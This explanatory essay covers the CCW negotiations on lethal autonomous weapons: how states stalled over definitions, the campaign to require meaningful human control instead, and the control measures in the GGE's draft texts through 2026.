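# Regulating autonomous weapons by required human control instead of by definition

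## How the talks on autonomous weapons got stuck on definitions

An autonomous weapon system is, roughly, a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Governments dispute the exact wording. Such a weapon doesn't need to contain any artificial intelligence. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), in *What are LAWS?*, counts landmines among the simplest cases, since a mine goes off when triggered, with no further human decision. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) More elaborate cases include missile defences, sentry guns and loitering munitions. Loitering munitions, which first appeared in the 1980s, are drones with built-in warheads that circle over an area until an operator or their own sensors find a target, and then attack it.

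In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged a moratorium on developing what he called "lethal autonomous robots". States took up the subject the same year. They have argued ever since about whether to ban or restrict these weapons, and for much of that time about how to define them.

### The treaty, the group and the law

Most of the argument has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons causing needless suffering to combatants or indiscriminate harm to civilians. Its main text is short and general, and the bans are in separate protocols. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* lists five: on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, on mines and booby traps, on incendiary weapons, on blinding lasers and on explosives left behind after a war. Any party may propose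 another protocol, and UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties as of March 2025.

Protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) mostly start from a type of object, and this habit shaped the talks on autonomous weapons. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes CCW negotiations as bargaining over what is "in" and what is "out", based on technical criteria that the weapons' owners and users devise. Autonomy fits this approach badly because it is a feature that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and to some parts of a weapon but not others.

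The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Its mandate included drawing up a working definition. All parties, observer states, the Red Cross and campaign groups may attend. The group works by consensus, and its *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) repeats this rule for both its proceedings and its reports. In practice, one delegation can keep a sentence out of a report or block the whole report.

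International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, underlies the talks and has three rules on attacks. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it proves unlawful. The GGE agreed at its first session that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, but its members disagreed about whether some weapons need a further rule, and which weapons those are.

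### Ways of defining the weapon

By 2020 there were many definitions of autonomous weapons. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) collected twelve from states and international organisations. These definitions use different criteria.

Some definitions are based on function. The US Department of Defense, in a 2012 directive, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly defines autonomous weapons by their autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Neither definition depends on how intelligent the machine is. Switzerland used a broader definition that covers any weapon that partly or fully replaces a human in tasks governed by international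 humanitarian law (IHL).

Other definitions go by degree of autonomy and cover only "fully" autonomous weapons. People usually describe the degree by saying that the human is "in the loop" (approving each attack), "on the loop" (watching and able to call an attack off) or "out of the loop". Germany's 2020 definition covers only weapons that "completely exclude the human factor from decisions about their employment". The Dutch proposal of 2017 covers a weapon that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria, where a human has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack after launch.

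A third group of definitions counts a weapon as autonomous only if it is sophisticated enough. British doctrine long described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* points out that this seems to require something close to general artificial intelligence. In 2018 China listed five basic characteristics: lethality, no human control at any stage of the task, no possibility of termination, indiscriminate effect, and "evolution", in which the device learns and expands its own capabilities beyond human expectations. In 2016 France's delegation combined a threshold of sophistication with one of degree, describing a weapon with no link at all to the chain of command and probably capable of teaching itself. It added that no such weapon yet existed.

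### One ban, three definitions

If a treaty's only operative sentence banned parties from using autonomous weapon systems, its scope would depend entirely on its definitions article. The table applies one definition from each family to three weapons. The first is a ship's close-in defence gun, which finds and shoots down incoming missiles by itself. The second is a loitering munition that a commander sends out to find a class of target, such as air-defence radars. The third is a future system that keeps learning in the field.

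| Does the ban cover it? | Function (United States, 2012) | Degree (Netherlands, 2017) | Sophistication (China, 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in defence gun | Yes | No, if the crew can switch it off | No |
| Loitering munition | Yes, unless the launch itself counts as selecting the target | Only if it has no abort link | No |
| Future self-learning system | Yes | Only if nobody can stop it | Only if it is also lethal, uncontrolled, unstoppable and indiscriminate |

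Under the functional definition, the ban covers weapons that navies have relied on for decades. The British government said that guns like the Phalanx, a common close-in weapon system, acquire and engage targets without human involvement, and it treated them as an exception to its policy that humans always make that decision. A state that signed this version would have to take such guns off its ships or rewrite the treaty.

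Under the Dutch definition, two munitions with the same sensor, warhead and software are classified differently if only one of them can receive an abort signal, whether or not an operator would ever have time to send it. A manufacturer could therefore take a product outside the ban just by adding a receiver. The definition also refers to targets "matching certain predefined criteria", so a learning system that had worked out its own criteria might arguably fall outside it.

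The ban based on the Chinese list would cover almost no weapons. A weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, so even a learning system would fall outside the ban if it had an off switch. Nobody has a weapon that meets all five, and using one would already be unlawful because it would attack regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. IHL forbids the use of inherently indiscriminate weapons, as the GGE recorded in 2019.

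This is definitional gaming, which means choosing a definition so that one's own present or planned weapons fall outside the rule. It also lets a government renounce a weapon without giving anything up. The British doctrine that set the "higher-level intent" threshold also declared that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The campaign group Article 36, quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, objected that such statements "could appear progressive" without constraining anything. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likewise conclude that the wording appears designed to serve a political aim. This is only an inference from the wording's effect, but a reasonable one. The ministry has since replaced the definition with a somewhat looser one.

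A single adjective can also exclude weapons from a rule. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 13 No. 2*, a civil-society record of the 2025 talks, reports that Russia argued "lethal" covers at least the ending of lives, might extend to damage to health, and excludes damage to objects. On that reading, the owner of a munition built to destroy radars could argue that the rule does not apply.

### Who wanted which words

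A state with close-in guns, loitering munitions or an expensive development programme has something to lose from a wide definition. A state with no such weapons gives up little by accepting one, and gains some protection from neighbours that have them. UNIDIR suspected as early as 2017 that some governments were avoiding a wide definition for fear of casting doubt on the legality of weapons they already had or would soon have. Norway's working description explicitly left out highly automatic weapons "already in use" that operate within tight limits of space and time. AFP reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that when the CCW parties met in November 2026, most states still favoured a binding agreement, while countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

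The United States adopted a wide definition even though it had the weapons, but it did so in an internal policy directive. The directive required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A state can easily accept a wide definition when the weapons it already has in service can meet the accompanying rule, but much less easily when that rule is a ban.

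Self-interest explains only part of the dispute, since scholars with no arsenal to protect also disagree. Lundgren and Wood, for example, say the functional definition covers landmines, and they count that as one sign that it is too broad to be useful on its own. Taddeo and Blanchard exclude landmines from their own definition because, they argue, a mine merely reacts to a trigger and pursues no goal. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) reports that the literature generally accepts that autonomy comes on a spectrum, and any line drawn across a spectrum is partly a matter of choice.

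Even plain verbs such as "select" are ambiguous. "Select" might mean that a machine chooses among objects at the moment of attack, or that a person chose the target signatures months earlier and the machine only matches them. UNIDIR observed that hardly any weapon truly selects its targets in the second case. The American directive has the same ambiguity, because it classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has already selected the individual targets or the "specific target groups". UNIDIR warned that commanders might come to treat "vehicles" as such a group. The loitering munition in the table could then fall outside even the widest of the three definitions.

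Governments also worried about different things. A government worried about unpredictability has reason to single out machines that learn, but learning is irrelevant to one that objects to delegating killing to any mechanism at all. The ICRC wanted its definition to include existing weapons because studying them might show what makes some of them acceptable. The Swiss definition was so inclusive that, on UNIDIR's reading, it could cover almost every modern weapon with a computer somewhere in its targeting process, and a government could object to that in good faith.

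Before the GGE first met, UNIDIR proposed a way around some of this. States could describe the whole category broadly, then decide which part of it to regulate. Switzerland and the ICRC both offered their definitions on those terms, without prejudice to any later rule. But a government that expects a ban will be reluctant to accept a definition that covers its weapons, even if it is promised that the ban will be narrower.

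### The first years of talks

The meaning of autonomy took up most of the GGE's five-day first session in November 2017, according to the Danish Institute for International Studies' *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 5 No. 4* records that Argentina asked for a precise and unequivocal definition, and that Italy called defining the systems a central step on which the rest of the work could build. Others thought it premature or unhelpful to start on definitions, and the group did not agree on any.

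The August 2018 session ended at 1:15 a.m. after its last scheduled day. Its only recommendation, according to UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*, was to continue under the same mandate. Over 2018 and 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles and agreed that autonomous functions in identifying, selecting or engaging a target were "among the essential characteristics" of the weapons that concerned it. But it left the features on which the narrow definitions depended (self-adaptation, predictability and the ability to redefine goals) on a list of potential characteristics for further study.

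After that, the group struggled to agree even on its reports. According to Digital Watch's running chronicle, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the 2020 round closed in April 2021 without an agreed substantive report, and in the 2021 round the group could not agree on conclusions. The 2022 report was brief, and its options still ranged from a binding treaty to no new legal measures. That November, Human Rights Watch complained in *An Agenda for Action* (2022) that nearly ten years of talks had not produced even voluntary commitments. The GGE did not adopt a characterisation of the weapon until September 2026, and Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), finds that it leaves key questions unresolved.

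The deadlock was less about definitions than the hours spent on them suggest. Stop Killer Robots (2019), the main campaign coalition, blamed a handful of military powers, "most notably Russia and the United States", for using consensus to hold the others back. The campaign is a party to the dispute, but the list of options supports part of its complaint. Some delegations thought existing law was sufficient, so they had little reason to help define a weapon for a treaty they did not want, and an agreed definition would not have changed their minds. The lack of a definition did give them a respectable reason to wait. Russia, for example, argued that humanity's understanding of such weapons was still too "approximate" for preventive restrictions.

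Anyone who wanted a rule therefore had reason to look for one that did not require agreeing on a definition first. The GGE's 2018 report warned that a purely technical threshold of autonomy would be hard to set because the understanding of autonomy changes with the technology, and it called for attention to the human element in the use of force. UNIDIR had already suggested considering first the role that people must keep, then the tasks that might threaten it, and finally the hardware. By October 2017, 19 states had declared support for a pre-emptive ban, and many more had endorsed the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control", though they had no shared definition of that either.

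## The case for requiring human control instead of defining the weapon

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as an attempt to hold the British government to its own words. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". In its 2011 doctrine, however, the Ministry of Defence had described an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting such an aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and "entirely legal" provided the controlling system had properly assessed the rules of war.

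In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 compared the promise with the doctrine and asked the government to explain what it meant by control. The paper came out on 23 April, the same day as Article 36's press notice *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), which also announced the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Article 36 had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots a year earlier. It now made the ban part of a larger demand for a positive obligation, meaning a duty to do something rather than a prohibition. States would have to keep every individual attack under meaningful human control.

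The word "meaningful" matters because some human control is nearly always present. Even the most independent weapon has a person who sets the terms of its mission, but Article 36 considered this insufficient. It wanted people to have enough information about the target and the likely effects, to start the attack deliberately, and to be accountable for the result. The words "individual attacks" matter because someone who switches on a system that then carries out a series of attacks, each requiring a new judgment about the target and its surroundings, no longer controls it in this sense.

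A similar idea had circulated among the scholars of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), to which Article 36's staff also belonged. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* recalls its author's proposal for a "Principle of Human Control" based on the sentence "machines shall not decide to kill". That sentence places a prohibition on machines, whereas Article 36 placed the duty on states, which can be asked how they carry it out.

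### How the phrase spread

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for CCW delegates that November, centered on what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks. In a statement to the delegates' meeting, Article 36 (2013) also urged them to concentrate on that question so that the debate would not be wholly about hypothetical scenarios. Human Rights Watch (2013), which was asking the same delegates for a comprehensive ban, also used the phrase "meaningful human control".

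By the first informal expert meeting, in May 2014, Article 36 (2014) was asking states to make control "an explicit legal requirement". The group accepted "appropriate", "significant" or "necessary" human judgement or involvement as other names for the same or a similar idea. Boillot (2014), speaking for the group in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014*, said that a treaty would establish a positive obligation of human control and, "by doing so", prohibit weapons that operate without the necessary control.

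The phrase then spread faster than agreement on its meaning. UNIDIR noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so one speaker might mean control over a weapon system, another over its critical functions, and a third over each attack. Human Rights Watch (2016) described the weapon as one that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had formed to ban a weapon, but according to its member UNA-UK (2018), it by then also saw an urgent need for a treaty to retain such control over the use of force.

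Governments moved more slowly. Germany's foreign ministry called the eleven guiding principles of 2019 a "politically binding regulation", but the campaign was inclined to think such principles were redundant. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) counted five legal principles among the eleven and none that referred to ethics. Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich and a member of ICRAC, still thought that a positive obligation of human control was moving to the centre of the debate.

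The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gave the idea its most influential backing in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2021) found the ICRC's proposed rules similar to the campaign's. Both would ban weapons whose behaviour people cannot explain or predict, which Human Rights Watch equated with a lack of meaningful human control. Both would also ban weapons that target people, and regulate the rest to preserve control. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) reproduces the ICRC's account of the problem, which is that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a "target profile", a generalised set of readings that stands for a target.

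### What a duty can do that a definition cannot

The case for requiring human control starts from what governments already accept. In 2013 the advocacy group Article 36 observed that no state was likely to defend a weapon that could roam at will, killing people without reporting back to anyone. Asking governments what control people must keep is less threatening than asking them to define a forbidden weapon, which invites them to game the definition. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), the international-relations scholars Rosert and Sauer quoted the French president, Emmanuel Macron, as "dead against" autonomous weapons and in favour of a human "go or no-go decision", a position he could take without settling what an autonomous weapon is.

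Rosert and Sauer also wrote that most governments "pay lip service" to meaningful human control, so their agreement may not commit them to anything. Article 36 itself expected governments to differ on the nature and extent of the control required. In 2021, according to Human Rights Watch, India, Russia and the United States still opposed a new treaty, arguing that existing law was enough. A shared principle gives negotiators a starting point, but it would not win over these governments any more than an agreed definition would have.

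A duty also applies to both old and new technology, because it falls on the people who use a weapon. Article 36's main example was the sensor-fused weapon, a munition that armies already had. A commander fires it over a chosen area, where its sensors search for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that matches. That might be a tractor, a lorry or a school bus, and the commander can do nothing about it after launch. Lawyers could argue at length over whether this is an autonomous weapon, but whether its use meets a duty of control depends on how large the area is, how long the weapon searches, and what the commander knows about who and what is there.

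The control people thought necessary for the British Brimstone missile changed with the war, although the missile remained the same type of weapon. Its radar compares what it finds with a stored target signature, and its crew can program it to accept targets only inside a set area. Article 36 reported that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to monitor each engagement until impact, so the British added ways for people to oversee the final choice of target.

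Close-in naval guns caused trouble for a functional definition. Sauer argues that a frigate's guns can select and engage targets by themselves and still be under human control, if they fire only at incoming missiles, for brief periods, on the uncluttered open sea. If a tank in a city had a similar capability, Sauer would want an informed person to trigger every shell. A duty to maintain human control therefore lets navies keep their guns while restricting the tank.

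International humanitarian law already works roughly this way. It governs attacks, and commanders make legal judgements about each one. No formula determines how much expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. The 2011 British doctrine treated this judgement as a hard problem that "some form of artificial intelligence" might solve, and the ministry expected the necessary technology in less than 15 years. Article 36 replied that this was not a problem to be solved. The law requires a person to make a moral judgement and answer for it, and a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot make that judgement. This reply doesn't depend on machines staying bad at the task, which has helped it hold up better than arguments that do.

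A duty of human control also shifts the burden of explanation to the state, which should be able to describe how it meets that duty. Under a ban on autonomous weapons, an outsider who suspects a breach has little evidence because, as Sauer points out, nobody can tell from the outside how far a weapon depends on human input. Article 36 wanted states to start by explaining how people control weapons already in service, since a government that cannot do so has no basis for assurances about future weapons. In 2014 the group found that neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects might match the target profiles of sensor-fused weapons.

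Requiring states to show that they have human control over their weapons is so far more of a political demand than a legal mechanism. Britain reviewed the legality of its new weapons but did not make the reviews public. The July 2024 version of the rolling text, the GGE chair's successive drafts of elements for an instrument, did little to change such practices. It called for legal reviews and internal reporting of incidents but did not require states to publish either, so a state would have to show control mostly to its own lawyers.

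Finally, if the same duty of human control covers both "automatic" and "autonomous" weapons, an owner gains nothing by relabelling one as the other. In the early years of the talks, some states called close-in guns "automatic" to keep them out of a debate about "autonomous" weapons, although Sauer finds no clear, agreed engineering distinction between the two words. Fitting an abort receiver would not help the owner either if the operator has no time to use it. Article 36 gave the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is "in the loop" but controls nothing of importance. A government could still pass off such supervision as control, and critics say the dispute over definitions has only moved to the word "control".

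### Rosert's case for writing control into the law

Elvira Rosert, who teaches international relations in Hamburg, proposed in 2017 that states codify meaningful human control as a principle of international humanitarian law. She and Sauer gave their reasons in a 2020 article. Campaigners had modelled their effort on the bans on landmines and blinding lasers, which, unlike autonomous weapons, are recognisable kinds of object. Autonomous weapons also leave no characteristic wound, whereas campaigners against landmines could show photographs of lost limbs.

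Rosert and Sauer conclude that states cannot ban autonomous weapons as a category and should prescribe human control over the critical functions instead. They note that the ban on blinding lasers drew on the rule against unnecessary suffering and the ban on landmines drew on the rule of distinction, but autonomous weapons do not necessarily break either rule. Even opponents of the weapons concede that using them could be lawful in some circumstances, and better technology may add to those circumstances. Rosert and Sauer think the weapons do violate the principle that people should keep meaningful control, but that principle is not yet binding law. Customary law gives some support to a related idea, that weapons must be controllable, but they consider this weaker support than a treaty rule.

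Campaigners who call the weapons unlawful are thus appealing to a rule that states have not yet made. Rosert proposes that states make it. Once the law requires human control, using a weapon without it is unlawful, whatever the weapon looks like and however accurately it aims. The campaign had begun to move in this direction on its own, and Rosert and Sauer note that its 2019 treaty outline embraced a positive obligation of this kind.

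A rule requiring human control needs a justification that will last. In their 2019 article *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warned against relying on machines' inability to tell soldiers from civilians. That objection lapses if engineers solve the problem, and in the meantime it implies that killing soldiers by algorithm is acceptable. They preferred to base the requirement on human dignity, because letting software make the decision to kill reduces the victim to a data point. They answered the complaint that dignity is vague by arguing that the law of war already depends on vague terms such as "civilian" and "proportionality".

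The argument from dignity is stronger than the argument from distinction, but it applies to fewer attacks. It applies to an attack on a radar only if the crew may be killed, and Sauer sees no humanitarian concern in autonomous defences that only destroy incoming munitions. Dignity therefore supports a strict duty of human control wherever a weapon may kill people. Extending that duty to every attack also requires Article 36's argument about the commander's legal judgement.

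The proposal also has a political drawback. Rosert and Sauer say that stigmatising a weapon depends on bright lines, and that "ban killer robots" only sounds like one. A duty that varies with circumstances doesn't provide a bright line either, and Sauer accepts that no single standard of meaningful control fits every case. The advantage is that the uncertainty is now about how an attack is conducted, where military lawyers already have to make judgements of degree, rather than about whether the rule applies at all.

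### A duty for every weapon, or only for autonomous ones

Supporters of a control requirement mean different things by it. In the strong version, states may not use any weapon without human control, whatever its technology. Article 36 took this position in its 2024 comments, saying that states must not permit any weapons system, or any practice in the use of force, that lacks meaningful human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) likewise open by saying that "all weapon systems, including autonomous ones" should remain under meaningful human control.

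In the weak version, the duty binds a state only when it uses a weapon that already counts as autonomous. The rolling text of July 2024, which Article 36 was commenting on, took this form. Its opening considerations linked control to lawful use for "weapon systems" in general, but its duties covered only lethal autonomous weapons systems, which it characterised in nearly the same words as the American directive of 2012.

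The weak and strong versions differ on borderline cases. The draft's characterisation excluded mines, although Article 36 pointed out that a mine meets the description exactly. The new duty would therefore not apply to mines under the weak version, but under the strong version it would apply alongside whatever the mine treaties already require. The strong version also forbids an officer from approving strikes proposed by software too quickly to check any of them, while the weak version forbids this only if the arrangement counts as an autonomous weapon.

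The July 2024 draft partly addressed the officer's case by extending the characterisation to weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation and so operate without context-appropriate human involvement. Article 36 welcomed this addition as a guard against bad-faith readings. But whether a weapon is covered then depends on the quality of human control, so someone must judge that control before knowing whether it is required. The addition also may not cover the officer's case at all, since a program that recommends targets is not obviously a weapon system.

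The weak version has the practical advantage of fitting the scope of the current talks. The agenda printed with the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one of the group's 2026 sessions, confines the talks to "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems". A rule for all weapons would also govern rifles and ordinary artillery, which few delegations came to negotiate about. But if the duty applies only to one class of weapons, an owner who gets a weapon out of that class also escapes the duty, which undermines the claim that relabelling gains nothing.

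Campaigners have mostly responded by defining the class as broadly as they can. Human Rights Watch's proposed treaty elements cover every weapon that selects and engages targets by processing sensor data, and begin with a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025), a statement to the GGE, asked states to keep their characterisation broad and leave any further work on a definition to treaty negotiations. For weapons with sensors, such a broad class brings the weak version close to the strong one.

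A second disagreement is about whether the duty is enough without a ban beside it. Boillot's 2014 remark implied that it was, since requiring control prohibits its absence. By January 2026 the rolling text contained positive obligations on control, but Human Rights Watch objected that month that the text did not make clear that a lack of control warranted a prohibition. It wanted an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack control. A duty on users does little to restrain a company that builds a weapon nobody could control, while the bans in Human Rights Watch's treaty elements extend to development and production. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, a note for the March 2025 session, claimed "wide support" for a structure with both prohibitions and positive obligations, though Article 36 itself advocates that structure.

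### Who backs it

In 2020, by Sauer's count, some thirty countries wanted to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately, and 26 of them were CCW parties. Rosert and Sauer describe the goal as an instrument that would require meaningful human control over weapons. Most of the supporters were from the Global South, and Austria was the only EU member among them. Rosert and Sauer thought there were too few supporters to make success likely, especially since no influential government had taken the lead.

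By 2026 the wording mattered less to some supporters. Human Rights Watch told the GGE that it would accept either "meaningful human control" or the drafters' phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", because how the concept was characterised mattered more than the term. At the session that opened on 31 August, Panama's delegate called paragraphs on human control the heart of the discussion. The delegate said the concept was "not new or vague" but the product of more than ten years of debate, and that it was necessary for working out who is legally responsible when an attack breaks the law. The long debate supports the claim that the concept is not new better than the claim that it is not vague, since a concept can be debated for ten years and remain unclear.

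Greece told the same session that keeping the weapons under human judgement and control was paramount. Bangladesh, which had joined other states in calling for immediate treaty negotiations, worried that human involvement might become "merely remote or procedural". Canada preferred to keep "human judgment and control" as a single concept but could accept other wording. Israel objected to the phrase because it might suggest continuous control over the weapon, and Singapore doubted that anyone could exercise such control in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

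The ICRC used the phrase "meaningful human control" again on 18 November, in the headline of its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), and had already answered part of that objection in its remarks to the session. It said the law did not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself, but people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It regarded this requirement as a consequence of existing rules. The advocacy group Article 36 had made a similar point in 2014, when it called control "implicit" in the law. It wanted an explicit rule because governments could read the implicit one differently, and it cited the British doctrine of 2011 as evidence.

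Even the supporters disagreed about how binding the duty should be. The ICRC held that every control measure in the draft was a minimum requirement for every autonomous weapon, with only the details varying from case to case. Canada, which had called this part of the text the heart of the week's discussions, wanted each state to choose among the measures according to its circumstances rather than have to apply them all.

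## What a control requirement would oblige a military to do

Canada and the ICRC were arguing over a list of measures. The list matters because an officer can't act on the phrase "human control" until someone turns it into orders about where a weapon may search, for how long, and what it may hit.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, concluded that users need "reasonable certainty about the effects" of an autonomous weapon in the place where it will operate. For this, they must understand both the weapon and the surroundings. They must also exercise judgement and intent in each specific attack, so they need some real influence over what the weapon does. The report followed a two-day workshop in 2019 at which experts worked through fictional uses of autonomous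 weapons on land, at sea and in the air.

Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon. On another view, it begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. A commander has more to judge if the attack begins at activation. Once the weapon is on, it endangers everything in its search area that fits the target profile, so the commander's legal judgement has to hold until the search ends.

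### Limits on the weapon, the place and the crew

Some of the measures limit the weapon itself. Designers and users can restrict the types of target it can attack, where and when it can search, and the type and number of its munitions. They can give it a no-strike list of places such as hospitals and schools, and a mechanism that shuts it down or destroys it if it malfunctions or leaves its area. But sensors measure physical properties, and legal protection often depends on other facts, such as how a building is being used. A house may be a lawful target while enemy troops are using it and protected after they leave, though it looks the same to a sensor. Boulanin and colleagues therefore doubt that limits on the weapon will be enough in most fighting.

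A force can also restrict the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out while it is active. Navies and air-defence units already warn ships and aircraft away by radio, and on land an army can put up barriers and signs. Armies also fenced and marked minefields, but these measures did so little to protect civilians that many states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. In a town, a force may be unable to keep people out. Even where it can, the user still has to make the legal judgements about distinction, proportionality and precautions.

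The remaining measures concern the weapon's operators, who need a data link, a view of the target and its surroundings, working controls and enough time to use them. Boulanin and colleagues adapt a four-step scale from Daniele Amoroso and colleagues. At the first step, a person deliberates about every target before any use of force. At the second, the person chooses from a list that the system provides. At the third, the person approves a target that the system has selected, and at the fourth, the person can only veto an attack. The first three steps describe remote control if the person deliberates adequately. If the person merely approves the machine's calculation without deliberating, systems at the second and third steps are autonomous weapons "masquerading as remote-controlled systems".

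Supervision also takes staff. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer. One drone with one payload needs three people, and ten such drones need 21. A military that hoped to reduce staff by fielding swarms would save very little under this rule. Even a full crew doesn't guarantee control, because people are poor at watching reliable machines for long periods.

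The three groups of measures can partly make up for one another. A ship's crew cannot check each missile in a large salvo, so the ship needs stricter limits on what its guns may fire at and when. An enemy may jam the data link, so a commander who relies on supervision also needs limits that work without the link. Weapons that attack people probably need close supervision everywhere, because a soldier can surrender at any moment. Weapons that attack only objects might not need close supervision in a few narrow settings.

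Some of the workshop's experts thought that better technology would eventually reduce the need for human control during an attack, while others thought that IHL requires human judgement however good the machine becomes. Both sides accepted the same three groups of measures as a minimum for now, so negotiators could adopt those measures without settling the dispute.

### The draft of December 2025, measure by measure

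The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the fullest statement of what governments were considering. Its first part characterises the weapon. Paragraph 6 of its third part sets out the control requirement, that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. Paragraph 7 lists five measures for achieving this.

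Under the draft, states "should" ensure control through these measures "inter alia", so the list is weaker than an obligation and open to additions. A state that skipped one of the five measures would not necessarily break the rules. Paragraph 2, however, prohibits the use of a weapon whose effects in attack users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. This wording was provisional and changed again before the GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, a date its chair gave to a United Nations preparatory meeting.

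**Chain of command.** The weapon must operate under a responsible chain of command and control, and a human must assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets. Before launching a loitering munition, someone with authority would have to decide that the planned search was lawful. According to the United Nations transcript of the GGE's session on 1 September 2026, the United States wanted to replace the assessment of "legal obligations" with an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, including civilian deaths and damage. The American proposal is arguably more useful to an officer, who would have to produce an estimate instead of a general assurance. China thought "responsible" too subjective and considered each country's understanding of its legal obligations an internal affair.

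Those responsible for using the weapon must be able to anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting what types of targets it can attack, how long and over what area it can operate, and how many engagements it can undertake by itself. The type of target determines which objects can trigger an attack, and the area determines how many of them the weapon will meet. The duration determines how out of date the commander's information can become, and the number of engagements determines how often the weapon can repeat a mistake. China wanted to keep only the restriction on types of targets because it found the limits on scale, time and area too restrictive. The chair's September wording had already dropped the limit on the number of engagements.

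**No significant change to the mission.** The system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation. A munition sent to find radars could not switch to attacking lorries if it found none. The measure doesn't forbid learning itself, so software could presumably still get better at steering through wind, although the draft does not define "significant". Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate IHL, since lawful updates might occur within limits that people had set beforehand. The September wording allowed changes that a human authorised. Belgium worried that this would let an employee of the manufacturer approve one, and wanted the human to be someone operating the system.

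**Deactivation.** People must be able to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", or it must contain a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The draft joins these options with "and/or", so a timer could satisfy the measure even if nobody can contact the weapon after launch. The United States objected to "timely" because IHL sets no abstract time limits on how long a weapon may operate. It proposed wording, based on the CCW's protocol on mines, that would have a force neutralise the weapon, where feasible, once it no longer served its military purpose. Finland said that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack.

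States should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and restrict its targets to "military objects" to reduce harm to civilians. The usual legal term is "military objectives", and a civilian object can become one through its location, purpose or use. The draft does not specify whether "military objects" covers a bus carrying troops.

The GGE on LAWS draft also covers preparations before battle. States should review the weapon's legality, test it in realistic simulations, and train the people responsible for it and give them interfaces they can understand. States should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Otherwise, a commander would have to set limits on time and area without knowing how often the weapon makes mistakes.

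### What the Red Cross wanted to add

By the summer of 2026 the GGE's draft report had dropped the restriction on targets and kept the other four measures. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep those four in their existing detail. It also defended the requirements for testing in realistic and variable environments and for adequately predictable and reliable targeting functions. The ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for starting treaty negotiations but wanted any treaty to include two further rules.

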